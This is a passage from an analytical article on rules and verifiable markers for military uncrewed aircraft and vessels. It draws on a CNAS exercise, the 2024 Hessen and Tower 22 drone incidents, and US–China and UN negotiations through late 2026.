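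Shugart thinks the rules should focus on what the other side can verify, because distrustful governments will suspect violations of any rule they cannot check. The table lists his judgements alongside what each item could show about purpose.

| Item | Can outsiders verify it? | What it could show about purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons aboard | On some craft, by looking | What the craft could do |
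| Position and movement | Yes, if they can detect the craft | Whether it is keeping its distance |
| Lights and markings | Yes | What its owner wants others to think |
| Voice or digital broadcasts | Yes, by comparison with other sensors | Usually identity and course |
| Remote control or autonomy | No | Very little |
| Programmed rules for opening fire | No | When it might attack |
| Which state controls it | No | Something, if that state's plans are known |
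| Nuclear weapons aboard | No | Whether a nuclear attack is possible |

An observer can confirm that an uncrewed system is displaying a required light or marking, but not that the information it conveys is true. A digital broadcast is somewhat easier to verify because radar can reveal a false position, though not a false statement about the payload.

Shugart's nuclear proposal also fails his own test, since he lists nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft among the things outsiders are unlikely to be able to verify. He reports one expert's worry that such a promise might conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing which ships, submarines and aircraft carry nuclear weapons. The promise could still be worth making. Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, no nuclear state had deployed an uncrewed submarine, fighter or bomber with nuclear weapons. Most governments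 would therefore be giving up something they did not yet have, although Russia would be giving up more because of its Poseidon.

### An exercise in the South China Sea

Shugart tried out his proposals in a tabletop exercise that CNAS ran with Stanford's Hoover Institution. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes an imagined crisis six years ahead, in which China had moved into disputed waters and airspace and the United States had sent an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides had large fleets of uncrewed aircraft, ships and small submarines.

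The experts who took part concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused them, or accepted them and then cheated. Breaking Defense compared this to driving carefully on a road with reckless drivers. Shugart argued that Washington would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway.

The comparison with careful driving is fair for collisions. If each side's craft behaves dangerously in 4 per cent of encounters, independently of the other's, at least one does so in about 7.8 per cent. If the United States cuts its own rate to 1 per cent and China does not, the figure falls to about 5 per cent. However, careful driving doesn't help other motorists learn where a car is going, and an American drone that follows every safety rule could still be finding targets.

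The exercise also suggested that players might set the rules aside in a full crisis, because uncrewed craft were useful for applying pressure without killing anyone. Shugart calls these craft a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, and his plan would let either side suspend every measure except the nuclear one at any time. That makes the plan easier to sign, but a suspension announced during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack, and the other side would have to interpret it just when its commanders were most nervous.

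One exercise with invited experts cannot show how often any of this would happen. Shugart also wrote the options the experts assessed, so their support for adopting them is weaker evidence than an independent test would provide. Their doubts about how the options would work in a crisis are more persuasive because they count against his plan.

### Two drones in 2024

An incident in early 2024 might seem to show how markers could help identify drones. On 26 February the German frigate Hessen, which was protecting merchant ships in the Red Sea from Yemen's Houthi forces, detected a drone it could not identify. According to the German defence ministry, the Germans asked their allies, but none claimed it. The Hessen fired two missiles, which both missed, reportedly because of a technical fault. The drone turned out to be an American MQ-9 Reaper.

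German press reports said the Reaper was flying without an active transponder and belonged to a separate American mission. The ministry said it became clear only afterwards that the drone was not hostile. The crew had good reason to be ready to fire, since the next day the Hessen shot down two drones that appear to have been attacking.

A working identification signal would probably have prevented the shots, because the Germans mainly needed to know who owned the drone. If they had known it was American, they would have let it pass whether it was filming, carrying missiles or on its way to bomb a Houthi launcher. Allies can solve this problem with encrypted transponders and shared flight plans. Rivals would not trust each other with either, and a state that knows a drone belongs to a rival still has to work out its purpose.

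The Reaper's crew also had a reason to stay silent. The Houthis had shot down another Reaper off Yemen a week earlier, and an open broadcast would have helped them find another. This risk is the strongest practical objection to public markers. An encrypted signal avoids it, but the people most likely to misread the flight can't decode the signal.

In the other incident, on 28 January, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit the living quarters at Tower 22, an American base in north-eastern Jordan, killing three soldiers and injuring dozens. American officials first told reporters that the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone due back at about the same time. If so, they made the reverse of the Hessen's error, and the incident shows a danger of relying on friendly signals, because defenders who expect a friendly drone may not fire on a hostile one.

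Within days, however, officials described a preliminary finding that the base had not detected the drone, probably because it was flying too low. If so, nobody misjudged its identity or purpose, and no marker could have made a difference. Both accounts came early and from officials speaking to the press, but the later one fits better with how hard it is to detect small, low-flying drones. Tower 22 is therefore poor evidence for or against markers. The United States responded on 2 February by striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, which fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that deaths make retaliation much more likely.

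### Why governments might refuse or cheat

Supporters of markers can answer the objection about stealth by limiting where markers are required. Broadcasting a drone's position does no harm on a public patrol, which the owner wants others to see, but it could seriously compromise a secret survey. A rule that required signals only near foreign warships, or only in agreed areas, would let honest owners keep their drones hidden elsewhere, where silent drones would be no more suspicious than they are now.

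Copying of markings is harder to prevent, but the laws of war address it for medical aircraft. Additional Protocol I lets these aircraft show their purpose with a red cross or red crescent, which they can supplement with a flashing blue light and special radio signals. The definition of medical aircraft does not require a crew, so a drone that carried only blood might qualify. Using the emblem to kill is perfidy, and medical aircraft may not carry equipment for gathering intelligence. They generally need the enemy's agreement before flying over territory it controls, and the enemy can order them to land for inspection.

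Few military drones could operate under such terms. Reconnaissance drones are used to gather intelligence, and in wartime the enemy is entitled to shoot them down, so no government would promise to spare them because they displayed a light. Supply drones are better candidates, but only when they carry cargo that both sides want to protect, which excludes ammunition.

The disputed Himalayan border between India and China offers a partial answer to the exercise's warning about crises. Agreements restricting weapons there did not prevent the deadly clashes that began in 2020, but Horowitz and Scharre think they probably reduced the number of deaths, since troops on both sides mostly fought without firearms. Shugart agrees, but adds that cooperation has since unravelled and that some Indians now consider the agreements almost meaningless. The case is also an imperfect guide to drones, because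 soldiers have practised holding their fire for years, whereas someone can remove a restriction from a drone's software in an afternoon.

Shugart, drawing on work by the arms control scholar Tong Zhao, reports that Chinese officials tend to think verification favors the stronger side, and that some Chinese experts believe the United States used it to pry into Soviet society. American negotiators usually hope that verification will create trust, while Chinese negotiators want trust first. Watching lights and flight paths in international waters should worry China less than inspections would, because it doesn't require letting anyone into a Chinese base.

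Better verification would not resolve a deeper conflict of interest. Shugart argues that Beijing deliberately makes American operations near China feel risky to discourage them. If he is right, a rule that makes encounters safer would remove some of China's leverage. There is some Chinese support for such rules, though. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's army, called in 2020 for measures covering military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. China also accepted CUES, which is voluntary and multilateral. Amending CUES may be more realistic than negotiating a new bilateral agreement, although any amendment would also be voluntary.

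### Negotiations in late 2026

Rules for autonomous merchant ships are behind schedule. When Shugart wrote, the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, expected voluntary guidance in 2025 and mandatory rules in 2028. It later moved adoption of the voluntary code to May 2026, and the mandatory code to 2032. The code covers the safety of commercial cargo ships and does not govern navies.

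The collision regulations apply to warships and already include signals that show what a vessel is doing. A trawler shows a green light above a white one, and a ship clearing mines shows three green lights. These signals work because a trawler's crew wants other ships to avoid its nets, and few captains gain by pretending to fish. Shugart wants the regulations amended to cover lights, sound signals and distress signals for uncrewed vessels. New lights could show that nobody is aboard or that a craft is out of control, but a hostile owner would have a reason to misuse a light meaning "only watching".

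The American and Chinese armed forces have resumed some of the contacts that were missing when Shugart described the risk of a clash. Their officers met in Hawaii in November 2025 for talks under a 1998 agreement on maritime safety. As of early December 2026, the two governments do not appear to have published any amendment extending their 2014 and 2015 rules to uncrewed craft. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this does not settle what an uncrewed submarine may carry.

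On 21 November 2026, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva decided to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that the governments did not settle whether the text would be legally binding. Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement.

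The Geneva talks are about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, and mainly about how much control people must keep over them. They do not cover unarmed survey or supply drones, even if a neighbouring country cannot tell them from weapons. Earlier drafts included limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon could operate. Other countries could observe whether a craft stayed within such limits, but they would first have to know that it was an autonomous weapon.
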